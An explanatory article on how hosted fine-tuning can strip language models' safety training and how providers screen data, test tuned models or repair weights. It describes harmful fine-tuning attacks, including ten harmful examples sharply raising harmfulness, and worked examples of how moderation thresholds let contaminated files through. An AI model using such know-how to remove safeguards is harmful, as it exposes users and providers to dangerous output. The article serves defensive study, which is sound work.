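# Rejecting or repairing: how providers of hosted fine-tuning can keep customised models safe

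## How hosted fine-tuning works and how it can weaken a model's safeguards

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished language model on a small, specialised set of examples. A bank might fine-tune a model to reply in its house style, and a hospital might fine-tune one to sort letters by department. Most such organisations own neither the model nor the hardware, so AI companies sell the work as a service called hosted fine-tuning. The customer uploads data, and the company, known as the provider, trains a copy of its model on the data, runs that copy on its own machines and charges for its use. One training run on one customer's dataset is called a fine-tuning job. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon among the companies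 that offered fine-tuning or had announced it.

A model's developer trains it to decline harmful requests before any customer uses it. Fine-tuning can undo part of that training, sometimes unintentionally. This loss is called safety drift, and a provider measures it against the reference model, which is the safety-trained model from before the customer's fine-tuning.

### One job, from upload to serving

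Suppose a company wants a chatbot for high-school students, an example that *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) raises as a warning. The company writes pairs of questions a student might ask and answers a good tutor would give. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the guide to a platform that OpenAI is now winding down, sets a minimum of ten pairs and recommends starting with fifty. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* sets the same minimum but recommends hundreds or thousands. When the company uploads its file of pairs, the service checks the format and size, but this check does not assess safety.

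Data screening, the provider's first chance to act, means checking the dataset's content before training and refusing the job if the data fail. Under Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the service looks for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm material. If it finds any above a set severity, the job stops, and the customer receives a list of the offending categories and is not charged.

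The provider then trains the starting model the customer chose, using any settings the customer picked, such as the number of epochs (full passes through the dataset). The job may wait in a queue and then run for minutes or hours. Because the provider runs the training code, it can add a training constraint, which is a change to the run meant to preserve the safeguards while the model learns the task. For instance, it could mix some example refusals into the customer's data.

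When the run ends, the provider can edit the finished weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, before anyone uses the model. This is called weight repair. The model must then pass a test, called the deployment gate, before the provider serves it. OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories and blocks it if too many answers fail in any category. Microsoft holds simulated conversations with the model and looks for harmful replies. A provider could instead run the gate first and repair only the models that fail.

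A model that passes gets its own address, and the chatbot company's software sends the students' questions there. A runtime filter can then inspect each request or answer. Unlike the four earlier checkpoints, this filter does not act on the fine-tuning job or the model's weights, so it can also be used with a model that nobody has fine-tuned.

Both companies let a customer start a fine-tuning job from the model that an earlier job produced. Drift could then build up over several small jobs, and a provider that compares each new model only with its immediate predecessor might miss it.

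### What the training changes

The method in this example is supervised fine-tuning: the data contain the right answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce them. A language model writes by assigning probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one), so it also assigns a probability to any complete answer. Let θ stand for the weights of the reference model and Δθ for the change that training makes to them. In the notation of Qi and colleagues, the training run looks for the Δθ that minimises

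Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where aᵢ is the wanted answer in example i, uᵢ is the user's message and sᵢ is the standing instruction that goes with it. The term −log p is a penalty. It is about 4.6 if the model gives the wanted answer a probability of 1%, and about 0.7 at 50%. Training nudges the weights, a batch of examples at a time, in whatever direction lowers the total.

No term in that sum measures refusal. If a change to the weights makes the model a better tutor but also more willing to help with a fraud, the penalty still falls. A training constraint therefore has to account for refusal.

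Storing a full set of a large model's weights for every customer is expensive. The usual solution is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021) and Microsoft uses in its service. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. It replaces a large table of weights W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B is a tall, thin table and A is a short, wide one. A square table with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers. If B has four columns and A has four rows, together they hold 98,304. For GPT-3 as a whole, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each customised model from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised models then need about 354 gigabytes, including one shared copy of the original, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

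Because B starts at zero, a LoRA-tuned model begins as an exact copy of the reference model, and BA contains every change the customer's data makes to it. For safety work, this means a provider can subtract BA to recover the reference model, or study BA by itself.

Refusal training, which created the safeguards, works in much the same way. Developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals. They usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model writes its own answers, a scoring system built from people's preferences grades them, and training shifts the weights towards answers that score well. The safeguards therefore exist only in the model's weights, with no separate safety module that a customer's job would leave untouched. Providers can't afford to restore them by repeating refusal training after every job, because the datasets are generally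 too large, according to *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024).

### What the provider holds, and who the customers are

The provider of a hosted service holds the customer's data, the reference model and the tuned weights. The customer has much less access. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker on such a service as someone who can only upload data and observe the output. A developer who releases open weights, which anyone can download, can use none of the checkpoints above, because people train the model on their own machines and the developer sees neither the data nor the result.

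Stanford HAI argued that hosted fine-tuning brings the risks of closed models close to those of open ones. That seems right for services with weak checks. But a provider can try to address a fine-tuning job that weakens a model's safeguards, and its success depends partly on who sent the data.

- **The malicious customer** wants the safeguards gone. The motive need not be to use the harmful answers: Huang and colleagues point out that someone might want to embarrass the provider or expose it to legal liability, since the answers come from its own servers. The hardest version is the adaptive attacker, who knows which defence is in use and changes the attack to suit.
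- **The customer with contaminated data** has harmful examples in the dataset by accident. The chatbot company might have taken its questions from an old student forum without reading every post. Huang and colleagues call accidental contamination more common than attack, though they offer no count.
- **The innocent customer** has data with nothing wrong in them, and the model drifts anyway. Examples of this kind can slip past filters that would catch openly harmful text, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes.

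A provider cannot see customers' intentions, so the three kinds of customer may look alike to it, but rejection affects them differently. It stops the malicious customer, at least until the next attempt. The customer with contaminated data can delete the bad examples and resubmit. The innocent customer has no bad examples to delete, so cannot fix the problem this way.

### Four measures

Two of the relevant measures describe a model, and two describe a check on fine-tuning jobs. For example, a provider might receive 1,000 jobs, 20 of them harmful. Its check flags 18 of the harmful jobs and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The provider also tests one tuned model, which declines 150 of 200 harmful requests and 12 of 100 harmless requests that only sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen computer process.

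| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Share of harmful test requests that the model declines | 150 of 200, or 75% |
| Over-refusal | Declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones | 12 of 100, or 12% |
| Detection rate | Share of harmful jobs that the check flags | 18 of 20, or 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless jobs that the check wrongly flags | 49 of 980, or 5% |

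If the reference model declined 190 of 200 harmful requests and the fine-tuned model declined 150 of the same requests, the drop in refusal rate from 95% to 75% is safety drift. Li and colleagues use "drift" more broadly to include a rise in over-refusal.

Of the 67 jobs that the check flagged, 49 were harmless, even though its false positive rate was only 5%. This happens whenever harmful jobs are rare.

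Huang and colleagues tested a moderation model that missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. These are error rates per example, not per fine-tuning job. A harmless dataset of 1,000 examples would get about 36 wrong flags at that rate, and whether the provider accepts the job depends on how many flags it tolerates.

### The 2023 finding

Most of this research started with a result that Qi and colleagues reported in October 2023. They found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's public service, raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. The rate for Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-Chat rose from 0.3% to 50.0%. They tested the models on 330 requests in 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers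 that scored 5. An evasive or useless answer can score below 5 without being a refusal, so the harmfulness rate and the refusal rate don't necessarily add up to 100%.

Stanford HAI's brief, whose authors include several of the same researchers, drew attention to how far the effect spread. The tuned models helped with kinds of harm that the ten examples had not covered, which suggests that the training taught them little that was new and mostly removed a general restraint. The study also found a smaller effect from harmless data: one pass through Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, took GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8%. (The starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own standing instruction.)

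These numbers come from a 2023 model and set of checks, and the team told OpenAI about the problem before publishing, so they are a poor guide to what a hosted service would allow today. The weakness in the models themselves has lasted longer. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ten harmful examples still quickly degrade refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later open model, including under LoRA.

### Why ordinary training erodes refusal

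Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that models might simply forget their earlier training, or that there is a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless. Forgetting must in some sense be part of the cause, but it does not explain why models lose refusal so much faster than everything else, and *RefusalGuard* concludes that generic forgetting alone is not an adequate explanation.

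A model's safeguards may depend on a small part of its weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored each weight in two Llama-2 chat models for its importance to refusals and, separately, to ordinary tasks. About 3% of the weights mattered for refusals but not for ordinary tasks. Deleting them raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from zero to over 90% and barely reduced general ability. This would help explain why a short training run can remove the safeguards.

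When Wei and colleagues froze the safety-critical weights during fine-tuning, the model resisted only minor changes, perhaps because training could still weaken its safeguards by changing other weights. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) question whether a model has a separate safety region at all. They identified the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights of five Llama and Qwen models, and found that later fine-tuning along those directions strengthened both useful and harmful learning. When the fine-tuning data was contaminated, removing movement in those directions made the model less harmful but also worse at the task. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because the first examined individual weights and the second examined directions of change. But if Ponkshe and colleagues are right, a training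 constraint that protects a safety region will also prevent the model from learning some of the skill the customer wanted to teach it.

Another explanation concerns the first few words of a model's reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and that safety training had changed the probabilities of the first few tokens far more than those of later ones. They also tested the raw Llama-2 model, which had received no safety training and gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests. When they forced its replies to open with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. Much of a model's apparent safety may therefore depend on how its replies begin. Fine-tuning on harmful data altered those opening tokens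 the most. I think a similar mechanism is plausible for harmless data, since a dataset of cheerful, direct answers also teaches the model how to begin, but the experiment with harmful data does not establish this.

 

A third dispute concerns which training examples do the damage. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning did comparable harm whether the examples had high conflict with safety training, had low conflict or were chosen at random. This challenges the widespread view that the damage comes from unusual examples that push the weights directly against what safety training had done. In the paper's tests, a hundred harmless examples were enough to break refusal badly, while accuracy on science questions dropped by only about 10%. The paper's explanation is that the model still registers a request as harmful, but its last layers no longer turn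 that signal into a refusal. In support, it shows that the internal signal for refusal still rises after fine-tuning, but a stronger signal for compliance now outweighs it. Adding a fixed refusal-style opening halved the success of harmful requests without changing the weights, which is consistent with the finding about first words.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* lists other possible explanations, including how closely the customer's data resemble the original safety data and whether training moves the weights out of a "safe basin" around the reference model. But the account that Guo and colleagues give is the most encouraging for weight repair. If the signal survives, restoring refusal should be easy, and in their experiments a few safety examples did restore it. Their results for LoRA are less encouraging, because it reduced the early damage but protected less and less as the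 customer's dataset grew.

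## What the main providers check, and what they have withdrawn

Customers know only what a provider publishes about its safety checks or reveals when a job fails. OpenAI and Microsoft screen training data and test the finished model before serving it. Google's Gemini tuning overview describes neither check. None of the three companies mentions weight repair in the guides and notices discussed below. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, and customers will not be able to start new jobs there from 6 January 2027.

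### How OpenAI screens training data

OpenAI has screened training data since it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023. OpenAI said in its announcement that the screening was meant to preserve the default model's safety features. According to ITPro's *Fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo opens door for company-specific models, GPT-4 level performance*, the data passed through both the Moderation API, a public tool that labels harmful text by category, and a moderation system based on GPT-4. This initial screening let through the ten harmful examples that Qi and colleagues reported on in October 2023.

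OpenAI's current guide describes the test of the finished model but not the screening of training text. The evidence that screening continued after 2023 comes from refusal messages that customers have posted on OpenAI's forum. According to the message quoted in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, the file either "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or is meant to produce a model whose answers would violate them. "Too many" implies that OpenAI tolerates some bad examples, but the message gives no number. The customer reports that the public Moderation API flagged none of the examples. If so, the screen for training files is stricter than the public tool or checks for something else, perhaps in the dataset as a whole, and customers cannot rely on the public tool to predict the result.

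Images are handled differently. According to OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning*, the company scans them before training, removes any that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to tell humans from bots), and trains on the rest. This is milder than refusing the whole job and suits a customer with a few contaminated examples, but the customer gets a model trained on less data than they supplied.

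OpenAI has also had to decide how much to tell customers whose data fail its checks. In the forum thread *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, someone who appears to work for OpenAI wrote that the company had at first kept its error messages vague to prevent abuse and was making them more specific. More specific messages help honest customers find and delete the bad examples, but they also help adaptive attackers learn where the limits are.

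### How OpenAI and Microsoft test the finished model

Microsoft introduced its tests of tuned models in a blog post on 21 May 2024, together with the public preview of GPT-4 fine-tuning (AliciaFrame, 2024). The fullest description of the tests is in an older Microsoft document for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The tests use simulated conversations, following Microsoft's approach to testing its base models. A tuned model fails if it produces harmful content "at above an acceptable rate".

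The two companies look for different things. The table matches the 13 categories that OpenAI lists with the four in Microsoft's document.

| Subject | OpenAI's categories | Microsoft's category |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | Violence; threatening harassment | Violence |
| Hate | Hate; threatening hate | Hate and fairness |
| Self-harm | Instructions; stated intent | Self-harm |
| Sexual content | Sexual; sexual content involving minors | Sexual |
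| Help with wrongdoing | Illicit acts; advice that violates OpenAI's policies | None |
| Data | Sensitive; highly sensitive | None |
| Ideology | Propaganda | None |

The gaps in the last column could matter in practice. OpenAI gives the phrase "how to shoplift" as an example of illicit content. A tutoring chatbot that had started to answer such questions would have lost part of its safety training, but it would not clearly fail any of Microsoft's four categories.

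Each of OpenAI's categories has its own pass threshold, but the guide doesn't give the thresholds, the number of test questions or the grading method. A fixed threshold also doesn't measure safety drift. If a provider allowed a failure rate of up to 10% in a category, a customer's job could raise the rate from 1% to 9% and the model would still pass. A comparison with the reference model would catch that change, but neither company documents one. Neither company's list includes over-refusal, so a model that declined every request would presumably pass.

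In *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, a customer posted the log of a job on GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI's system validated the files in seven seconds, trained for about 47 minutes, created the new model and then began to evaluate it. The test's name, "refusals_v3", suggests that OpenAI measures refusals directly and has revised its method at least once. The evaluation hit an internal error, and the whole job failed after three retries. For this customer, an unfinished test had the same effect as a failed one, which is the cautious way to design a check before deployment.

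Intermediate versions of the model are a less obvious problem, because they may behave differently from the final one. OpenAI saves the model at the end of each of the last three epochs, and the customer can use any of these versions. A test of the final model is weak evidence about the others. OpenAI promises in its guide to assess "the resulting model" but doesn't mention the earlier versions in that context. Microsoft is clearer about a related case. If a customer pauses a job, the version saved at that point can be deployed only after safety evaluations.

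### What Microsoft fixes and what it leaves to customers

Newer Microsoft documents confirm the main points of the older one, which could be out of date. The transparency note on Microsoft's OpenAI models, which is recent enough to include a warning about GPT-5.4, still describes evaluating both the training data and the tuned model's outputs. Its paragraph on these steps does not mention the four categories or the simulated conversations. Both may still be in use, but only the older document describes them in detail.

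The note also confirms that Microsoft sets the thresholds for these evaluations and that customers cannot change them. Customers can, however, configure the runtime filter, and some have permission to loosen it. That permission does not carry over to training. One customer, Ayala (2025), complained about this in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* after the data for a classifier failed the check for violence.

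According to Microsoft's data-privacy document, last revised in October 2025, the only test result the service logs is whether the model is "deployable or not deployable". This protects the customer's privacy, and the customer still learns which categories failed. But without the underlying scores, Microsoft probably can't tell a model that passed easily from one that barely passed, or follow drift that builds up over successive jobs.

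Checks continue after deployment. According to the same document, Microsoft's runtime filter covers tuned models as well as base models. A separate system looks for patterns of abuse across a customer's requests and may select a sample for review, first by an AI model and then, if necessary, by authorised staff. Some customers can get approval to opt out of the human review.

Microsoft leaves much of the remaining work to customers, asking them in the transparency note to choose and clean their data, remove personal information, test the tuned model on varied inputs and monitor its answers in use. It warns that a model can pick up stereotypes from its training data, repeat the data word for word or lose general knowledge. It does not list safety drift from harmless data among the risks of fine-tuning, so a customer who followed the advice closely would have no reason to expect it.

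Microsoft also hosts fine-tuning for open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Ministral. The transparency note covers the models in its Azure OpenAI service, so it does not show whether these other models go through the same tests. A deployment gate would achieve less for them, because a customer whose fine-tuning job fails the tests can download the same starting model and train it elsewhere. Microsoft would still avoid serving the result itself.

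### What Google documents

Google's documentation mostly covers how to make a model do its task well. *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains how to choose a model, upload a dataset and set the number of epochs and the size of the LoRA-style add-on, and it recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. The steps for creating a tuning job include no screening for harmful content and no safety test that the model must pass. The sample code prints an address for the tuned model as soon as the job ends, then one for each intermediate version.

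Customers can ask for an automatic evaluation when training finishes, though this feature is still in preview. They choose what it measures. Google's sample measures fluency. A customer could write a safety test instead, but nothing in these steps makes deployment depend on the score.

Google's overview of supervised fine-tuning also leaves out harmful-data screening and safety gates. The limitations it lists concern dataset size and the lack of a service-level guarantee. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a dataset can have up to ten million text examples, far too many for a customer to read. Google might still screen data without describing the process there, or rely on filters that cover all use of Gemini. But a customer can't learn from the overview what would cause Google to refuse a job, or whether anyone tests the tuned model for safety.

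Google suggests turning a model's "thinking" (its reasoning before it answers) off or down to the lowest setting after tuning, because the model has learnt to do the task without it. Microsoft's transparency note, however, says that reasoning makes OpenAI's o1 safer, since the model can think through the safety rules and apply them. If the same is true of Gemini, a tuned model that runs without reasoning loses some protection, regardless of how tuning changed its weights. A fair safety test would have to use the settings that the customer will use.

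### What happens to a model that fails

When a tuned model fails, OpenAI and Microsoft leave the customer to fix the problem and don't offer to repair the model. In its sample message, Microsoft names the failed categories and asks the customer to review the dataset and resubmit the job. OpenAI also names the failed categories and suggests using them to decide what to target in retraining.

OpenAI or Microsoft could be editing weights without announcing it, for instance by applying a light repair to every model before testing it. But a provider that could reliably repair failed models would have little reason to block them and ask for new data, so the error messages suggest that neither company has an automatic repair that works on every failure. The same documents don't mention training constraints, although a provider could use those without saying so too.

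OpenAI's advice comes close to asking customers to apply a constraint themselves. It suggests they look to its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, for ideas for "additional training data". A customer whose model had become too willing to help with illicit acts could write examples of good refusals and add them to the dataset. For an innocent customer, this is more useful than Microsoft's suggestion to review the data. But it leaves safety work to someone who may have no experience of safety training, while OpenAI has the reference model, the test questions and the scores. Judging by complaints such as *Fine-tuning blocked*, many customers struggle even to find out why they were refused.

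### OpenAI's withdrawal of self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is now withdrawing the service to which these checks belong. OpenAI's deprecation schedule gives the following dates.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never run a fine-tuning job can no longer start one |
| 2 July 2026 | The same limit applies to organisations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days |
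| 14 October 2026 | OpenAI gives notice that it will shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and two versions of GPT-4o, as well as GPT-4o mini |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers lose the ability to start new jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | The models in the October notice shut down, together with every model that customers have tuned from them |

The last two dates are so close together that a customer who trains a GPT-4.1 model just before the deadline will be able to use it for little more than a week. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of the three models in OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning, is not on the list of upcoming shutdowns, so models based on it may last longer. OpenAI also says developers can in some cases arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

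OpenAI's notices are a little confusing. OpenAI promises that tuned models will keep running until it deprecates their base models, but elsewhere in the schedule, a "deprecated" model is one that still works but whose retirement OpenAI has announced. GPT-4.1 has had that status since October. Tuned versions shut down on the same date as their base models, according to the schedule, which resolves the conflict.

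Customers are also losing a tool for testing their models. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation dashboard to close on 30 November 2026 and directed customers to another tool, Promptfoo. In its fine-tuning guide, OpenAI urges customers to set up evaluations before training and to run their own checks in addition to the company's.

OpenAI gives no reason for the decision in the schedule, in the update of 8 May 2026 at the top of *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API* (2024), or in the email that a customer quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. That customer guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money, but there is as little basis for that as for treating the withdrawal as a safety measure.

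The effect on safety depends on where the customers go. The models they could tune at OpenAI were already old, and OpenAI now recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for new work. Some customers may decide that a newer model with good instructions does the job without fine-tuning, which removes the risk of drift. Others may move to Microsoft, which lists the GPT-4.1 models for fine-tuning. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), published in February, added that Microsoft would let current customers keep training those two older models. Customers who move to Microsoft will be subject to its checks instead of OpenAI's 13 categories. Others may train an open-weight model on their own hardware, with no provider to check it.

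### Access by invitation

Besides inspecting jobs, a provider can limit who may submit them, as Microsoft does for reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5. In this method, the customer supplies questions and a grader that scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the GPT-5 version is "generally available", but only by invitation, and interested customers must contact their Microsoft account team.

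This kind of training is harder to screen than supervised fine-tuning, because a provider that read only the examples would miss much of what the training rewards. Each example ends with the user's message, so the dataset has no answers for the model to copy. Much of what the model learns depends on the grader, which can be a simple text comparison, another AI model with scoring instructions or a program written by the customer.

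Microsoft doesn't give that reason for restricting access, though it would be a sensible one. It also fits poorly with Microsoft's decision to offer the same method for an older reasoning model, o4-mini, without an invitation. The restriction therefore applies to the model, not the method, and could just as well reflect limited computing capacity or commercial priorities. Microsoft doesn't state what it looks for in a customer.

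OpenAI seems to have tried a version of this more clearly aimed at safety. In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, the apparent employee described a "trust tier" in which the company reviews what its partners, large and small, intend to do. Such a review can consider information that isn't in the dataset. A hospital and a fraudster might upload similar files, but the hospital can prove who it is and explain what the model is for.

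Restricting access works best against malicious customers, who have to pass as legitimate before uploading anything and have more to lose if caught. It does little about contaminated data and nothing about the drift that harmless data can cause. Its effect also depends on how the provider chooses customers. During the wind-down, OpenAI has selected them by their past use of the service. Under that rule, a long-standing customer keeps access whatever its purpose, while a hospital applying for the first time in June 2026 would have been refused.

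## The case for refusing: screening data and testing the finished model

When a dataset or a tuned model fails their checks, OpenAI and Microsoft refuse it and leave the customer to fix the problem. The provider has the reference model and far more expertise than the customer, but its responsibility for safety is a serious reason to refuse. The tuned model runs on the provider's machines, and *Surgery* (2026) argues that this makes the provider fully responsible for safety and may expose it to legal liability. Refusing a dataset prevents the harmful weights from being created. If the provider blocks a model after training, no customer can use the weights and the provider can delete them. A provider that repairs the model instead has to rely on the repair for as long as the customer uses the model.

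Refusal also keeps the evidence simple, because customers use the same model that passed the test. Any later edit to the weights produces a different model, and the earlier result may not apply to it. A provider that repairs a model has to test it again, so repair can't replace the deployment gate.

The best argument for refusing a model is probably that a provider can do so without knowing why fine-tuning weakens safeguards, which researchers still disagree about. Testing the model's answers works under any of the competing explanations, whereas a training constraint that protects a safety region of the weights assumes that such a region exists.

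Finally, a refusal lets the customer know that something was wrong, and Microsoft doesn't charge for the training run even if the model fails testing after training. The company with the tutoring chatbot can delete the bad posts from its old forum data. If the provider had quietly repaired the model, those posts would still be in the file for the next job. This argument is much weaker for a customer whose data is harmless, because there is nothing to delete.

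### Scoring examples one at a time

The simplest form of data screening uses a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories. It scores each example separately in each category, for instance from 0 (harmless) to 1 (clearly violent). The provider flags any example that scores above a set threshold, then uses the flags to decide whether to accept the dataset. It might, for example, refuse any file in which more than 6% of the examples are flagged. If the provider refuses the file, the job stops before anyone has paid for training.

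A general-purpose language model with written instructions can replace the classifier. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) used a small Qwen model to grade each example from 0 to 5. The instructions covered problems ranging from financial advice without a disclaimer to openly harmful statements. A provider can change what the model screens for by rewriting the instructions, without training a new classifier.

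The second rule matters more than it might seem. Suppose the tutoring company uploads 1,000 examples, and the provider screens them with the moderation model that Huang and colleagues tested. The model would flag about 36 examples even if the whole file were harmless, so the provider has to set its limit higher than that. With a limit of 60, the provider would almost never refuse a harmless file. But if ten of the 1,000 examples were harmful, the model would flag about nine of them and 36 of the others. That total of 45 is well under the limit, so the job would go ahead. The file would need about 27 harmful examples before the expected number of flags reached 60.

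The provider could instead delete every flagged example and train on the rest, as OpenAI does with images. In this case, it would remove nine of the ten harmful examples along with 36 harmless ones.

Whether a file passes screening can also depend on which model the customer wants to fine-tune. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reports that OpenAI accepted a file for GPT-3.5 and refused the same file for GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI may apply stricter rules to more capable models, or it may have been using an older screen for the older model.

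### Judging the dataset as a whole

Some problems are visible only across many examples. A file might contain thousands of polite, harmless answers but none in which the assistant declines a request. No single example deserves a flag, but a person who read the whole file might notice the pattern.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) automated this kind of reading in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*. Their auditor is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, with tools and instructions to investigate one fine-tuning job. It can open individual examples and request a summary of the complete dataset. To produce the summary, another language model summarises the data part by part, and the partial summaries are then combined. This makes it harder for a few bad examples to go unnoticed in a large file.

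The auditor can then query both the tuned model and the reference model and compare their answers. If it finds something suspicious in the data, it can write requests to test for that problem. An audit typically takes about 20 steps and ends with a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider chooses the score at which it refuses the job. The audit combines data screening with a deployment gate, since the auditor needs a finished model to query. The best version caught only 56.2% of harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate, but the test consisted entirely of attacks that ordinary content moderation had missed.

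An auditor of this kind can also explain its decision. Its report lists what it found in the data and which of the model's answers confirmed the suspicion, so the provider's staff can check the evidence before they refuse a paying customer.

### Estimating what each example will do to the model

A third kind of screen estimates how training on an example would change the model, regardless of whether the example looks harmful. It usually uses the gradient, a list with one number for each weight that shows in which direction and how strongly the example pushes that weight during training.

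Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, score an example x as

g(∇L(x)) · ∇S

L(x) is the training penalty for the example, and this penalty is large when the model gives the wanted answer a low probability. ∇L(x) is its gradient, and g stands for the adjustments the training software makes before updating the weights. S is a measure of safety, and ∇S is its gradient. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results.

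For S, the method compares how strongly the model favours "I" (as in "I can't help with that") and "Sure" as the first word of its reply to a harmful request. This is a crude measure of refusal, but unlike the percentage of harmful answers, it has a gradient.

If a model has only two weights and ∇S is (1, 3), an example with an adjusted gradient of (3, 1) scores 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6. This calculation is made without examining what the example says. Training moves the weights against the penalty's gradient, so a positive score means that learning the example would reduce safety. An example with an adjusted gradient of (2, −1) scores −1, so learning it would make the model slightly safer.

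Ideally, a provider would train the model with and without each example and compare the results, but that would take a separate run for every example. Hu and colleagues prove that their score, averaged over the course of training, approximates this comparison when the training steps are small. In practice they simplify further and compute the score only once, on the reference model, with a single harmful request. This takes about as long as one epoch of training, so it adds about 25% to the time of a four-epoch job.

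GradShield uses this score only if a model trained on the whole dataset fails testing. If the model passes, the provider serves it with almost no extra work. If it fails, the provider scores the examples, removes the worst, trains again from the reference model and tests both safety and performance on the customer's task. It can adjust the cut-off and repeat the process a few times, and it refuses the job if no version passes both tests. Hu and colleagues present this as an improvement on direct rejection, because a customer with a few bad examples still gets a working model. However, the method still depends on a test that can identify the models a provider should refuse to serve.

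Reddy and colleagues designed their method for much larger datasets. It compares each example's gradient with those of 43,469 known unsafe answers and gives a high score to examples that push the model in a similar direction. To save time, it computes gradients only for the last four blocks of the network and compresses each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. The team processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end processors. At that rate, one processor would take about half a minute to screen a job with 1,000 examples. The scores came from a very small Qwen model but proved useful for training larger models from other families, so a provider might be able to use one small model to screen data for several products.

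A cheaper kind of signal comes from the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, took harmful requests, paired each one with an answer that complied and an answer that refused, and recorded the model's internal state for both. They then computed

v = (average state when complying) − (average state when refusing)

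This gives a direction, v, inside the model that represents compliance. The method automatically picks the layer where the two kinds of answer are easiest to tell apart. It then measures how far each training example shifts the model's state along v and treats the examples with the largest shifts as the most dangerous.

These methods only rank examples, which is not enough reason to refuse a job, because even a perfectly safe dataset has a worst 20%. The results are also hard to explain to customers. The examples that Reddy and colleagues removed included a disproportionate number of arithmetic word problems and simple coding tasks, while Zhang and colleagues found more risk in open-ended questions with long answers. A customer told that their arithmetic problems were unsafe would learn very little about what to do next.

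Researchers also disagree more fundamentally about whether the damage can be traced to particular examples. Reddy and colleagues start from earlier evidence that a small part of a dataset causes most of the damage. Zhang and colleagues attribute the model's growing compliance to the combined effect of all the examples, though some contribute more than others. A good screen can remove the damage if it comes from a small part of the data. If the damage is spread across the dataset, removing the worst examples will leave much of the problem, and the provider has to judge the fine-tuning job by the model it produces.

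### Testing the finished model

In a deployment gate, the provider tests the tuned model on a fixed set of harmful requests, sorted into categories. A judge, usually another AI model, decides whether each answer is harmful. The provider then compares the share of harmful answers in each category with that category's threshold. If any category is over its threshold, the provider doesn't serve the model.

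Testing the finished model measures the outcome directly, so it catches drift that nobody could have found by reading the data. A content screen would have flagged little in Alpaca, the set of everyday instructions that made GPT-3.5 Turbo more harmful in the 2023 experiments. A test that rejected models with a harmfulness rate above 10% would have accepted the reference model (5.5%) and blocked the tuned one (31.8%), whether the damage came from a few examples or from all of them.

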